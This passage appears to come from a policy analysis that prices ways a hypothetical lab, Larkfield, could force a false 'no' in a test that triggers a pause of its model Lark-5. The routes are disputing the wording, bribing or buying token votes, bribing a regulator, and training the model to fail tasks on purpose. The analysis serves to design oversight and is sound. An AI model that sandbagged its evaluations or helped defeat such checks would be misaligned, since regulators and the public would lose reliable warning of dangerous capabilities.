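The token count is about six months older than the price, but the count seems to change slowly. *UMA Emissions Reduction*, a proposal on UMA's forum, reported 21.6 million staked tokens around December 2024. *UMA Emissions Reduction #3* put the yearly rewards at 4.1 million tokens and the rate of return at 20.7%, which implies 19.8 million staked. Betmoar showed 19.5 million later in June. The third proposal would have cut the rate of return to 15.1%, and it warned that voting power might fall further than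 expected. The current total could therefore be lower.

Persuading more holders to stake would not solve the problem, because all 132 million UMA tokens are worth $27.1 million, and 65% of that is $17.6 million, less than the bets alone. Today's deposits would be worth $800 million only if each token cost about $40. According to CoinMarketCap, UMA's highest price was $43.37, in February 2021.

### Four ways to get a false "no"

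Suppose Lark-5 would pass a fair test with 62 tasks and Larkfield wants a "no". Larkfield holds no bets, so its only gain is the outside stake. For each way of cheating, the review estimates how large that stake must be before the attempt is worth its expected cost.

Under a token vote, Larkfield could hire engineers and lawyers to argue in the voters' chat channels that the question's wording excludes three tasks. Suppose this costs $500,000 and has a one-in-four chance of working. Larkfield would expect to profit if avoiding the pause is worth more than $2 million to it.

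Both figures are assumptions, but the Iran peace market Dina described shows that one word, "permanent", can put a ruling in doubt. UMA states that the "correct vote is determined by majority consensus", according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

A trusted reviewer would not make this route more expensive, because it could not fairly punish voters for accepting a reasonable reading of "help".

A regulator can ask the evaluator to explain the logs and must give reasons for its decision. The review therefore assumes that Larkfield would need a $5 million campaign with a one-in-five chance of success, which would be profitable on average if Larkfield had more than $25 million at stake. The campaign could be entirely lawful.

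**Source data.** Larkfield could train Lark-5 to fail a few tasks on purpose. The review assumes that this costs $2 million and that the legal fine is $1 billion. Token voters cannot demand Larkfield's training records, so the assumed chance of discovery is only 5%. The expected cost is $2 million plus 5% of $1 billion, or $52 million.

A trusted reviewer does not change that figure, because the voters would have relied honestly on a false score.

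A regulator with access to the records might catch the deception 20% of the time, and could then order the pause after all. Larkfield would keep its gain in the other 80% of cases. If *E* is the outside stake in millions of dollars, cheating breaks even when

0.8*E* = 2 + 0.2 × 1,000,

so *E* is about $253 million.

There is better evidence for the cost of buying a token vote. In June a winning answer needed 12.85 million UMA tokens, worth $2.6 million at the December price. Larkfield could pay holders the full value of their tokens to vote "no" and let them keep the tokens. It might need to persuade relatively few people. According to Betmoar, 17 of the 332 voters in one round held about 94% of the tokens committed so far, while voting was still open.

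A payment much smaller than $2.6 million might be enough. UMA set the penalty for a wrong or missed vote at 0.1% of a voter's stake. If the bribery failed, voters with $2.6 million in tokens would lose about $2,600 in total, plus their share of the reward for voting correctly. Large holders would probably also want compensation for a fall in the token's price, so the review uses $2.6 million as a cautious estimate. It also assumes that enough holders would accept a bribe.

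Larkfield could instead buy tokens of its own. It would need 36.8 million, about half of the unstaked circulating tokens, to hold 65% of the enlarged total. They would cost $7.5 million at the current price, though buying so many would push the price up sharply. Even at ten times the current price, they would cost $75 million, or 15% of the assumed outside stake.

The ban on larger training runs before the ruling removes a cheaper option for Larkfield, which is to prevent a ruling. Larkfield could buy 10.7 million tokens for about $2.2 million and hold just over 35% of the vote, enough to block every answer. When the current system launched, UMA allowed a question to be deleted after four failed 48-hour rounds. Without the ban, Larkfield might carry out larger training runs during those eight days of voting and then face no ruling.

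Adding a trusted reviewer does not raise this price. The reviewer could confiscate the bribed voters' tokens but could not reverse the ruling, and Larkfield's payment would already cover the voters' $2.6 million loss.

With deposits so far below $800 million, the question would go straight to the reviewer under the protocol's rule. The second version would then resemble a regulator's ruling, but the reviewer might lack the legal power to demand Larkfield's records.

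A regulator has no tokens to buy, but Larkfield could bribe an official. Suppose it spends $10 million, half of such bribes are exposed, and an exposed bribe brings a $1 billion penalty as well as the pause. Bribery is then profitable only if the outside stake exceeds $1.02 billion. Legal influence through appointments or future jobs could be cheaper, but the review has no good basis for estimating its cost.

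**Price.** Trading cannot start or stop this pause directly, because the pause legally depends on the ruling. A low price might persuade some token voters that "no" will win, but this effect has no separate value in the review.

### Where each version fails

The next table shows how large the outside stake must be before each route pays. "Evidence" means the main inputs come from UMA's rules and market data or from the contract's terms. "Assumption" means the main inputs are guesses.

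| Route | Token vote alone | Token vote with trusted review | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | $2 million (assumption) | $2 million (assumption) | $25 million (assumption) |
| Source data | $52 million (assumption) | $52 million (assumption) | $253 million (assumption) |
| Votes, or the official who rules | $2.6 million (evidence) | $2.6 million (evidence) | $1.02 billion (assumption) |
| Price | No direct effect (evidence) | No direct effect (evidence) | No direct effect (evidence) |

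Wording is the cheapest route in all three versions, but its cost figures are among the least certain. The case against the two token votes does not depend on those figures, because buying the votes costs almost as little.

With an outside stake of $1 million, none of these routes is profitable for Larkfield. The token vote alone is still unsafe, because traders with $20 million in bets could afford a $2.6 million bribe. At $10 million, Larkfield can profit from attacking either token vote through the wording or the voters, but not from attacking the regulator's ruling. At $100 million, altering the source data also becomes profitable under both token votes, as does a campaign over the wording against the regulator. At the assumed $500 million, deceiving the regulator's evaluator is profitable too, but bribing the official still is not.

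The regulator's version could be made stronger. With $500 million at stake, a $5 million campaign over the wording would be worth trying unless its chance of success were below 1%. The regulator could bring the chance closer to that level by publishing examples of permitted and forbidden help before the test, and by having the evaluator repeat any task in which an engineer intervened. An exact rule would also leave the regulator less room to favour Larkfield.

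If the chance of discovery were 20%, a fine would have to be about $2 billion to deter false test results at the same stake. A ban on larger training runs might work better because its cost to Larkfield rises with the value of training. Suppose a year's ban costs Larkfield four times as much as the 90-day pause. If *p* is the chance of discovery, cheating on average gains Larkfield (1 − *p*)*E* and loses it 4*pE*. Ignoring the small cost of the deception itself, cheating stops paying once *p* exceeds 20%, whatever the value of *E*.

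The regulator would then need to estimate the chance of discovery but not the outside stake. Abaluck's proposal combines the threat of such a ban with regular audits to check that evaluators receive complete information. The audits would matter as much as the length of the ban, because cheating would be profitable at almost any stake if the chance of discovery were 10%. A training ban would also not deter a supplier or an investor who interfered without Larkfield's knowledge. A government might hesitate to stop a major company from training for a year.

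### Changing the pause to a mandatory review

Now suppose a "yes" requires the regulator to investigate Larkfield within 30 days while training continues. The regulator can order a pause if it finds a danger, and can open an investigation without a "yes".

If the true answer is "yes", Larkfield still has a lot to lose. Suppose the investigation has a 60% chance of leading to the same 90-day pause, which makes it worth $300 million to avoid. If the regulator would investigate half the time even after a false "no", the false ruling is worth only $150 million. The deposits needed for a token vote fall from $800 million to

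($20 million + $150 million) ÷ 0.65 = $262 million.

This is still about 64 times the value of UMA's deposits. Every route that was profitable against the two token votes at $500 million is still profitable at $150 million.

The change helps more when the regulator makes the ruling. With an outside stake of $150 million, falsifying the test result no longer pays, because the break-even stake is $253 million. A campaign over the wording still pays if its chance of success is above about 3%. These results depend on the regulator's willingness to investigate without a "yes". If it never did, the outside stake would return to $300 million and falsifying the result would pay again.

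A mandatory review also greatly reduces the harm from a false "yes". Suppose Lark-5 is below the threshold and a rival would gain $100 million from a pause but only $5 million from the bad publicity of an investigation. Either way, the rival would profit from a $2.6 million bribe to token voters. But a pause triggered by the false ruling would cost Larkfield $500 million, while an unnecessary review might cost about $2 million, the figure used earlier.

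The regulator would get more warning if the review started when the market price suggested that Lark-5 would pass. But Larkfield could then delay the review by trading, at an expected cost of only about $28,000 in the earlier market-maker example. Larkfield's contract prevents this by tying the review to the test result, so the review begins only after the model has the capability.

### Questions for a reviewer

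Before a legislature adopts such a trigger, a reviewer should be able to answer these questions:

1. What exactly starts the action, and what happens if nobody gives a ruling?
2. Who gains from each possible answer, including people with no bets, and how much of that estimate depends on figures they supplied?
3. If token holders vote, what are their deposits worth today, and who will suspend the trigger if the token's price falls?
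4. How many test results would have to change to reverse the answer, and who decides whether each one counts?
5. Who can alter, delay or withhold the evidence, and how likely is the regulator to find out?
6. Who can change the wording, the source or the judge after trading opens?
7. What may the laboratory do while it waits for a ruling or an appeal?
8. Who can reverse a false ruling, and can they act before the laboratory finishes training?
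9. If the answers to these questions are too uncertain to justify an automatic pause, would a mandatory review be enough?
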